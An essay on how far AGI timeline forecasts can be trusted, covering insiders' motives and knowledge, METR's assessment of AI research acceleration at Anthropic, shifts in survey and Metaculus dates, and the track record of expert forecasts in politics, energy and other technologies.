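Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, made a clear forecast that failed. In a podcast in January 2022, he argued that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By 2023, little more than a year later, OpenAI's models could answer such questions. LeCun chose the example himself, though one correct answer doesn't refute his broader view that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world.

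In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use today's kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. So far companies are using these models more, but the deadline of January 2030 is still three years away.

### Motive or inside knowledge

Company heads gain from early dates. Investors are more willing to pay for expensive data centres if they think AGI is close, researchers want to work where they think it will happen, and journalists report bold claims. Musk made his forecast about two months before xAI announced raising $6 billion. Anthropic put "late 2026 or early 2027" in a submission that asked the US government for particular policies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR studied its research.

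Sceptics have interests too. Brooks runs a robot company, Robust AI. Its website carries his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (2026), and in his mid-2026 review he compares the company's robots favourably with Waymo's cars. LeCun left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to language models, so it would benefit if he were right about them. Marcus has written books and a popular newsletter on the failings of current AI. Anyone who has argued for decades that a method can't work will find it embarrassing to change their mind.

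None of this shows that a forecast is wrong. A company head with a financial motive may also know about unreleased models, and both would lead to early dates. To separate the two, we would need evidence that would look different depending on whether motive or knowledge led to the early date.

One such test compares a company's public and private statements. If early dates were mainly advertising, the public claims should be bolder, but in a case from August 2026 they were not. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, the company gave a best estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

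That is evidence against simple exaggeration, but Anthropic also had a reason to understate the figure, because its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July. The private estimate was also of the current speed of research, not the date of AGI.

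A second test is whether outsiders move towards a company's view once they see its inside information. METR spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's data and staff, and found that scores on the company's index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi points out that METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Zvi argues that people at the AI companies had been saying much the same thing as METR for months, and that outsiders should have believed them.

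This is the best evidence so far that insiders knew something others did not, but it has serious limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this drawback but argued that the details would help competitors go faster. Some of the remaining evidence comes from staff. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That measures something different from the company's overall progress, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows how much more impressive a self-reported number can sound.

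People who give up money for their views provide a third kind of evidence. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and kept giving early dates when he no longer worked for an AI company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI, has pledged to donate his shares in the company (Zvi, *AI #195*). A wish to raise an employer's value does not easily explain their views. But they could still be sincerely mistaken, and the selection effect described earlier would apply to them as much as to anyone else who chose to work at these companies.

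Sarma and colleagues suggest that investment is also informative, because the people who build data centres lose money if they are wrong. Their investment is better evidence that they expect people to buy AI services than it is evidence about AGI, since a data centre can pay for itself without any AI that matches human experts.

LEAP found that people in the AI industry forecast much as other experts do, which suggests that neither motive nor inside knowledge has a strong effect on forecasts, at least among ordinary employees. This may not hold for chief executives, because few employees see all the information a chief executive sees.

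A better test would use dated, probabilistic forecasts that a company's staff made privately before the outcomes were known. If those forecasts were later than the chief executive's public dates, motive would be the more likely explanation for the public dates. If they were just as early and proved more accurate than outsiders' forecasts, inside knowledge would be more likely. No leading AI company seems to have published such a record. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about, but an independent forecaster would still need the kind of access METR had and the right to publish what it saw.

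## What the movement of forecast dates shows

Revisions to forecasts can suggest a bias before anyone knows when the event will happen. If people repeatedly move their forecasts earlier, their old dates may have been too late. AI researchers have done this since 2022, moving their median date for HLMI from 2060 to 2042. But this is only moderate evidence that the old dates were too late, because much of the change may come from one surprise, the success of language models.

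### The test

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that an event will happen by 2040. They think there is a one-in-four chance that next year's news will raise this to 50%, and a three-in-four chance that it will lower it to 10%. The average of their possible future probabilities is then the same as today's:

(1/4 × 50%) + (3/4 × 10%) = 20%

If forecasters expected their future estimates to average 30%, they would already have reason to say 30% today. The wiki article *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Vladimir_Nesov, Ruby and colleagues) explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

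The rule applies to the average change, not to the direction of most changes. The person in the example expects their probability to fall three times out of four. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people often wrongly assume that a rational forecaster can never predict the direction of their next change. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives the example of a sports match where one side has a large lead. The leader's chance of winning usually rises slowly until the end, but occasionally collapses. A run of small changes in one direction is therefore normal.

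Large changes are more informative. An unbiased forecaster's current forecast equals the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by probability. A forecaster who starts at 20% therefore has at most a 40% chance of reaching 50% next year, and even that requires the forecast to fall to zero in every other case. If bad news could lower it only to 10%, the limit is 25%. A single rise of this size is weak evidence of bias, but similar rises on many unrelated questions would be strong evidence.

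### Why the test doesn't work directly on median dates

The rule holds for the probability that an event happens by a fixed year, but not for a median date, which can be expected to move even when the forecaster has no bias.

Suppose someone gives AI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2060, and will find out next year which is right. Their median today is 2060. Next year it will be either 2030 (40% likely) or 2060 (60% likely), which averages 2048, so they should expect their median to move 12 years earlier on average. With the two probabilities swapped, the median today is 2030 and next year's average is 2042, so they should expect it to move 12 years later. In both cases, they should expect their probability of AI by 2040 to stay the same on average.

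Median forecast dates also move later as time passes, as with the forecaster described earlier who always says "twenty years" because the yearly chance is constant. Applying the test therefore requires first converting the dates into probabilities for a fixed year.

### How the dates have moved

The researcher surveys are the longest series with stable wording. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the 2016 questions almost exactly. The 2019 survey doesn't belong in the series because its organisers reworded many questions.

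Metaculus has two well-known questions on general AI. One is about "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass several tests, including a Turing test and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The technology site The Decoder once reported a median forecast of January 2026 for this question, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. The other question, written by Anthony (2020), is about the "first general AI system". It is harder because the system must also have general robotic skills, such as assembling a model car. The other requirements, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, are passing a difficult Turing test, averaging 90% on the MMLU exam questions, and scoring 90% on a set of programming problems.

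The AI 2027 team forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates again in August.

LEAP has no earlier AGI date to compare with its 2026 forecast, but it repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040. Panellists rated the impact on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

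| Forecast | When forecasters gave it, and what they gave | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' median for HLMI | 2016: 2061; 2022: 2060; 2023: 2047; 2024: 2042 | Grace and colleagues; Portfolio for 2024 |
| Metaculus median for weakly general AI | Early 2020: around 2050; December 2024: December 2026; July 2025: May 2027; June 2026: June 2028 | The Decoder for 2020; Metaculus |
| Metaculus median for the first general AI system | October 2025: June 2033; March 2026: September 2032 | Anthony; Longterm Wiki |
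| Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Around January 2026: late 2029; April: mid-2028; August: November 2027 | Kokotajlo and colleagues; Lifland and colleagues |
| Lifland's median for an automated coder | Around January 2026: early 2032; April: mid-2030; August: January 2030 | Kokotajlo and colleagues; Lifland and colleagues |
| LEAP experts' average for AI's impact by 2040 | 2025: level 7.86; 2026: level 8.06 | Forecasting Research Institute |

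### The surveys moved earlier

Researchers hardly changed their date for HLMI between 2016 and 2022. They then moved it 13 years earlier in a single year and, according to Portfolio's figure, another five years earlier by December 2024.

The change looks smaller when measured as the probability of HLMI by a fixed year. The 2022 forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060. If the chance rises steadily between those years, it is about 27% by 2042. The same calculation gives about 40% for the 2023 survey, and the 2024 figure is 50%. The median moved 18 years earlier, but the probability of HLMI by 2042 rose by only about 23 percentage points.

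If the researchers' forecasts were unbiased, the probability they gave to HLMI by 2042 had at most a 54% chance of rising from 27% to 50%, and only if it would otherwise have fallen to zero. But researchers in 2022 can't have expected to rule out HLMI by 2042 within two years. If contrary evidence would have lowered their forecast to 20% instead, the chance of the rise was at most about 23%. The change is therefore mildly surprising if the forecasters were unbiased, and it is some evidence that the 2022 date was too late.

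Other dates in the surveys moved differently. The median for FAOL went from 2136 to 2164 between 2016 and 2022, then back to 2116 in 2023. The date for solving a great open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, also seems to have moved later. In 2023 respondents expected this in 27 years, or around 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a median of about 2054 for the 2024 survey. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the proof. If the proof holds, the apparent move to a later date was in the wrong direction, less than two years before the problem was solved.

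### Metaculus moved later, but by less than time alone would explain

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved later by a year and a half, so the event was still forecast to be about two years away. This may mean that the forecasters had been expecting it too early.

The probabilities suggest otherwise. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. If the chance rises steadily between these dates, the forecasters thought it about 34% likely that the event would happen by 20 June 2026. On that day the question was still open. With no other news, they should have lowered their probability for 2 May 2027 from 50% to

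(50 − 34) / (100 − 34) ≈ 24%

and their median should have moved to about spring 2029. In fact Metaculus showed a median of June 2028, and its quartiles imply a chance of about 32% by 2 May 2027. The date had moved later by less than the passage of time required.

Either the year's other news favoured earlier dates, or forecasters had not fully allowed for the lost time. The second is plausible, since *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* acknowledges that its author is slow to revise forecasts on questions they don't follow often. In either case, the move from 2027 to 2028 is not evidence that the 2025 forecast was too early. This calculation assumes a smooth curve through three dates, but modest changes to that curve would not eliminate a difference of most of a year.

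The forecast date for the first general AI system has moved both later and earlier. A forum post written after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, copied on Longterm Wiki, gives a median of around mid-2030. By October 2025 the date was three years later, and by March 2026 it had moved nine months earlier.

### The AI 2027 authors changed direction

While writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an explosion in AI ability from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did (*AI Futures Model*, 2025).

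Newspapers reported this change as a retreat, and several outlets made it look larger than it was by comparing an old most likely year with a new median, as a summary on Longterm Wiki explains. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* contrasted the scenario's "most likely year" of 2027 with the new model's dates in the 2030s.

Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier in 2026. In April they explained that METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had assumed. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. His August forecast gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, which implies a chance of between 80% and 90% by late 2029. Around January, he had put the chance by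 late 2029 at 50%.

The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues now all think such a system will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. In the forecast that Ord reproduced, Kokotajlo gave a similar event only a 27% chance by the end of 2028, a deadline one year later.

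These reversals count against the idea that the authors always lean towards early dates, because forecasters with that bias would have to keep moving their dates later. They also show that the direction of one revision is a poor guide to the direction of the next. The December 2025 model gave later dates largely because the authors had come to expect AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Eleven months later, METR estimated a speed-up that was very unlikely under the authors' updated model.

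### One surprise or several

Sarma and colleagues argue that the general shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. The calculations differ, but the people making the forecasts follow the same news, so the success of language models could have shifted all three sets of forecasts at once.

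Todd's record shows how one uncertainty can affect many forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older rate, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the two. This is reasonable if both are equally likely. But the fast trend continued, and several of his forecasts were too low. For example, he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says he corrected his assumptions by the end of 2025.

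A single surprise should change forecasts sharply once, after which they should be as likely to move later as earlier. The survey's HLMI date moved earlier in both 2023 and 2024, which is slightly better evidence of bias than a single jump, but two changes in a row aren't enough to rule out chance.

### Copying and changing groups

Forecasters also draw on one another's forecasts, and sometimes say so. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI's contribution to coding speed was doubling every five months. According to Lifland and colleagues, surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about three and a half months, and Kokotajlo chose a longer period partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. The April update also gave some weight to repeated predictions by researchers at AI companies that research would soon be automated.

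Copying can be sensible, since other people may know something useful, but it also spreads any error the first forecaster made. Copying doesn't favour early or late dates. In this case, Kokotajlo's deference to his colleagues made his forecast later.

The surveys have a different problem, because each round reaches mostly new people. The 2023 round drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues had similar views. When they compared 2022 and 2023 using only answers to the fixed-probabilities wording, the change was too large to be chance. Even the fixed-years wording, which produces later dates, gave a shorter wait in 2023 (34 years) than the combined 2022 forecast (37 years). The change in sample is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 13-year shift. It could still matter if people who joined the field after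 ChatGPT expect faster progress than those already there.

LEAP avoids this problem by asking the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. The experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters by 0.39. But 74% of them stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.

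The test applies directly to these figures, because they are averages for a fixed year. The rise suggests that the panel, especially the superforecasters, had expected slightly too little from AI, but it is not firm evidence about dates. In 2026, the institute asked for an AGI date for the first time. It defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their jobs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

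### Overreaction to recent news

A move to earlier dates doesn't show that the old dates were too late unless the new ones are more accurate. Forecasters who give too much weight to recent news will also move their dates a long way, and later have to move them back.

There is a way to detect this. For a probability p, measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For an unbiased forecaster, the average squared change in p equals the average fall in uncertainty. In the first example, the forecast went from 20% to either 50% or 10%:

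- average squared change: (1/4 × 0.3²) + (3/4 × 0.1²) = 0.03
- uncertainty before: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- average uncertainty afterwards: (1/4 × 0.25) + (3/4 × 0.09) = 0.13

The fall in uncertainty is also 0.03. If a forecaster instead goes from 50% to 20% and back to 50%, the squared changes add up to 0.18, but the forecaster is no more certain than before. Anyone can do this once, but someone who does it on question after question is overreacting.

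The AI 2027 forecasts look a little like this. Kokotajlo's central date went from 2027 to 2028, then to "around 2030", and in November 2026 he again expected a major milestone in 2027. The milestones differ, so the dates can't be compared exactly, and each change followed real evidence. But the latest change depends heavily on a single uncertain estimate. When Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to METR's figure for November, it gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The date moved later when they also fitted the model to a smaller speed-up in May. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

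In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi argues that many people who responded to METR's report were only making a correction they should have made months earlier, when AI companies were already describing rapid progress. He thinks others overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If the forecasters have overreacted, they will probably have to move their dates later again during 2027, as they did in 2025.

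## How well experts predict other technologies and events

Forecasts of other technologies have erred in both directions. Wind and solar power became cheap sooner than specialists expected, while self-driving cars and cultured meat arrived later than their makers promised. Political experts did little better than chance on questions a few years ahead. Technology forecasters were more accurate about computing than about most other subjects.

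### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known test of expert forecasts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost twenty years, he collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked each of them about four countries, two of them outside the person's field. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a ruling party losing its majority, keeping it or strengthening it. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

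*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives the total as about 29,000 predictions, while an account quoted by the blogger ayjay (2010) gives 82,361. The larger number probably comes from counting the three probabilities in each answer separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

The average expert did only a little better than random guessing, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Simple rules that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the experts. The table converts Tetlock's scores, as reproduced by Muehlhauser, into percentages. "Short-term" means one or two years ahead, and "long-term" usually means three to five.

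| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| In the expert's own field, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| In the expert's own field, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Outside the expert's field, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Outside the expert's field, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

Specialist knowledge made almost no difference to accuracy. Accuracy also fell less for longer-range forecasts than people often claim. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than this had led him to expect.

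Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the economist Bryan Caplan defended the experts by arguing that the study made guessing look good. It asked only hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so nobody could lose points by predicting, for example, that an economy would grow by a million per cent. Berkeley students who took part did very badly, so the experts did know something. But this defence doesn't apply to the experts' comparison with simple rules, which were tested on the same questions.

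Tetlock also found that some experts were consistently better than others. Experts who explained events through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more. The better group beat chance and sometimes beat the simple rules, though not by much.

### What later tournaments improved

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in forecasting world events. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won.

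In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that people working in teams were 23% more accurate than those working alone. The project also grouped its best performers, the superforecasters, into teams. Part of its success came from how it combined forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of whether skilled generalists beat specialists, first credited one result to superforecasters, but later changed this to the project's "best-performing aggregation method".

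Muehlhauser reports that about a year before a yes-or-no question closed, the project's ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the right side. Superforecasters were well above chance, and about as accurate as they were four months before the close. This suggests that their accuracy might fall slowly over longer periods, which the tournament did not test.

### Scored technology forecasts

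In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?" About 45% were rated accurate, according to a summary by Muehlhauser (2017). The best predictions included the widespread use of computers in business and television broadcasts direct from satellites to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

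Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90% to 95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser found a reason to take this literally rather than as a loose remark. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought the main 100 more than 83% likely. They were therefore very overconfident.

Accuracy varied by subject. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. He suggests that forecasters could extend steady trends in the cost and power of computers, which were already visible in 1967. The economist John Kay reached a similar view of the Hudson Institute's work in *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998).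 He wrote that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

A list of innovations expected by 2000, like Kahn and Wiener's, can show that a forecast was too early but rarely that it was too late, because an innovation that arrived in 1975 still counts as a success. Forecasting computers well also doesn't guarantee forecasting AI well, as the 1964 Delphi study's IQ forecast shows.

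Forecasts of military technology showed a similar pattern. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested system, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

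These scores probably overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats and left out statements too vague to judge, and nobody knows how many of the forecasts would have seemed obvious in the 1990s. The scores also leave out important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation, because missing a technology can do as much harm as making a false prediction.

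*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a larger statistical study, gives a much lower figure. About 38% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones. A forecast counted as successful if its error was no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so an event predicted in 20 years had to happen between 14 and 26 years after the forecast. Of the nine features of forecasts tested, only the method and the distance into the future significantly affected accuracy.

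This rule explains much of the difference from Kott and Perconti's 76%. They asked whether a technology existed by a deadline, which is easier to predict than roughly which year it would arrive. If a technology arrived 15 years before the deadline, the forecast would pass their test but could fail under this rule. Predicting whether AGI will exist by 2050 is therefore easier than predicting when it will arrive.

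The same study has the most direct evidence on bias. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. But if they could measure errors only for events that had happened, this result leaves out the forecasts that were too early by the widest margin.

### Forecasts more than ten years ahead

Muehlhauser looked for a large, varied and well-designed study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but did not find one. Most old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast, for example, gave 1972 to 1988 as the dates for "reliable" weather forecasts but did not define "reliable". Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, and few studies recorded what a simple rule would have predicted at the time. Even the organisers of the most famous forecasting exercises seem never to have checked the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

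Muehlhauser then commissioned the group behind the 2013 study to assess more than 400 long-range forecasts, but its scoring was often odd. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that certain space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the group counted the forecast as wrong by 13 years. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

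Tetlock's older data have since provided some better evidence. In 1988 he asked 13 people whether countries such as Pakistan and North Korea would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question and others about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

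Specialists did clearly better than the others on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. At 10 and 25 years, they also beat a rule that predicted no change and one based on how often such events actually occurred. When specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, it happened 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the others. Expertise did not help on borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092.

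The errors again went in both directions. Both groups expected too many new nuclear powers, though the specialists overestimated by less, and too few border changes. These results don't support the suspicion that experts exaggerate the dangers they study.

The study shows that some forecasts made 25 years ahead can be useful, but it is a weak guide to AGI. Only 15 of the participants counted as nuclear specialists, and everyone spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that most of the questions were easy, the forecasters were unusually good, or both.

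AGI would be unprecedented, so the study's questions about nuclear war may be a closer comparison. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave such a war an average chance of 5% within ten years, while others gave it 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that an early war would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 and the others 0.73. A single such event can change how forecasters rank, even if the winners were only lucky.

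### Energy costs fell faster than experts expected

Energy is the clearest case outside AI in which expert forecasts were too late. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Experts made some of the forecasts by giving a range of possible costs, and simple models fitted to past data produced the rest.

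One type of model uses Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever built doubles. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. After three doublings the cost is 0.8³ ≈ 51% of its original level, and after five it is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. A forecaster who knows the right percentage but expects three doublings when there are actually five will predict a cost more than 50% higher than the real one. The other type of model uses a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

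CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* reports that models forecast the costs of six energy technologies better than experts did. The models' central estimates were closer for five of the six, and the actual cost fell within their ranges more often. But both the models and the experts expected too little progress in almost every technology. In their summary of the same study, Verdolini and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector.

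If so, the six errors are more like one surprise than six independent ones. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* also relays a warning that the comparison covers a single period. The longest forecasts were for only about ten years.

Wind power is another example. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be about half what experts had predicted in 2015. Many published cost projections for solar panels and batteries are also still too high, according to *Clean technology cost projections*. But the participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon removal.

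When the experts made these forecasts, solar panels and wind turbines were already on sale, with years of price data, while carbon removal at scale was still mostly a plan. Forecasters can easily underestimate how much a working technology will improve and overestimate how soon an unproven one will work.

### Self-driving cars and cultured meat arrived late

Companies developing self-driving cars and cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells) had prototypes but no product on general sale. These are some of their best-known forecasts:

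| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021, when people still drove almost all its cars |
| Ford, 2016 | A car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services by 2021 | Ford never launched it, and the company developing its self-driving system closed in 2022 |
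| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Hampton Creek, later Eat Just, 2017 | Cultured meat on sale by the end of 2018 | First sale in Singapore in December 2020 |
| Memphis Meats, later Upside Foods, 2017 | Cultured meat on sale by 2021 | First US sale in 2023 |

All five forecasts were too early, but by very different amounts. Hampton Creek gave itself about 18 months and took about 42. Memphis Meats was only two years late, though it began with one restaurant. Waymo opened a driverless robotaxi service to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. The biggest error was about how quickly robotaxis would spread, and AGI forecasts could be wrong in the same way if forecasters assume that a successful demonstration will soon lead to widespread use.

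These cases are weaker evidence about experts than the energy study. The forecasters had the same commercial reasons as the heads of AI companies to name early dates, whereas Meng and colleagues used forecasts that researchers had asked experts to give. Publication bias also affects the list, because people who thought cultured meat would never be affordable had no date to announce. The cases are therefore a good guide to announcements by company heads, but a poor one to surveys.

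Writers cite these two technologies because they are famous disappointments, just as others cite solar power because it was a famous success. A fair estimate of how often forecasts are too early would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. The studies by Albright and by Fye and colleagues come closer to this, but their results differ on whether early dates are more common.

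### When expert judgement can be trusted

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), James Shanteau compared professions with good records of judgment, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, with those with poor records, such as stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists. The successful experts tended to work on problems that recur, to learn whether they had been right, and to judge physical things rather than human behaviour. They could also break problems into parts and often had formal tools.

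Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors in judgement, and Gary Klein for studying the skill of people such as fire commanders. Despite these opposite starting points, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert can see are reliably linked to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance, as poker does. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is not evidence of skill, because people can feel sure of a judgement when neither condition holds.

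Forecasts of AI benchmarks meet these conditions much better than forecasts of AGI do:

| Condition | Benchmark scores a year ahead | Date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The problem recurs | Yes, with each new model and benchmark | No, it happens once |
| Feedback is prompt | Within months | Possibly not for decades |
| The outcome is clear | Usually a published score | Disputed, because definitions differ |
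| Past patterns are a guide | Partly, though scores can jump suddenly | Trends exist, but nobody knows what level amounts to AGI |

Few people have had the long practice that Kahneman and Klein require, even at forecasting benchmark results. The contests began in 2021, and the tests change so quickly that experience with one may not carry over to the next. But feedback seems to help, since Steinhardt's forecasts were close to the results a year after he saw how far off the first contest's forecasts had been.

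Researchers who forecast AGI get regular feedback on their experiments but none on their dates for AGI, so they may learn which methods work without getting better at predicting when AGI will arrive. This could explain why even highly skilled AI researchers can give answers that change with the wording of a survey question.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their conclusions may not apply to forecasts based on calculation. An astronomer can trust a prediction of an eclipse a century away because the laws of motion have passed many other tests. To forecast AGI in a similar way, researchers would need a well-tested law linking computing power or time horizons to the ability to do all intellectual work. They have measured trends in both, but still rely on judgement to link those trends to AGI.

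Tetlock's nuclear specialists are a better challenge to the two conditions, since their 25-year forecasts did well even though they had no feedback on forecasts of that length. In place of that feedback, they could compare several countries that had already built nuclear weapons and see which others had the motive and the means. AI researchers have no such cases to compare, because nobody has built AGI yet.

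*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts have been poor at predicting the cost of new technologies directly, but can reliably rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site. A 2024 study used such ratings and the history of similar technologies to forecast costs. For solar and wind power, its forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. AI researchers could likewise report how much of their own work current systems can do, but there are no earlier cases to use for turning those reports into a date for AGI.

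## The case for and against giving these forecasts weight

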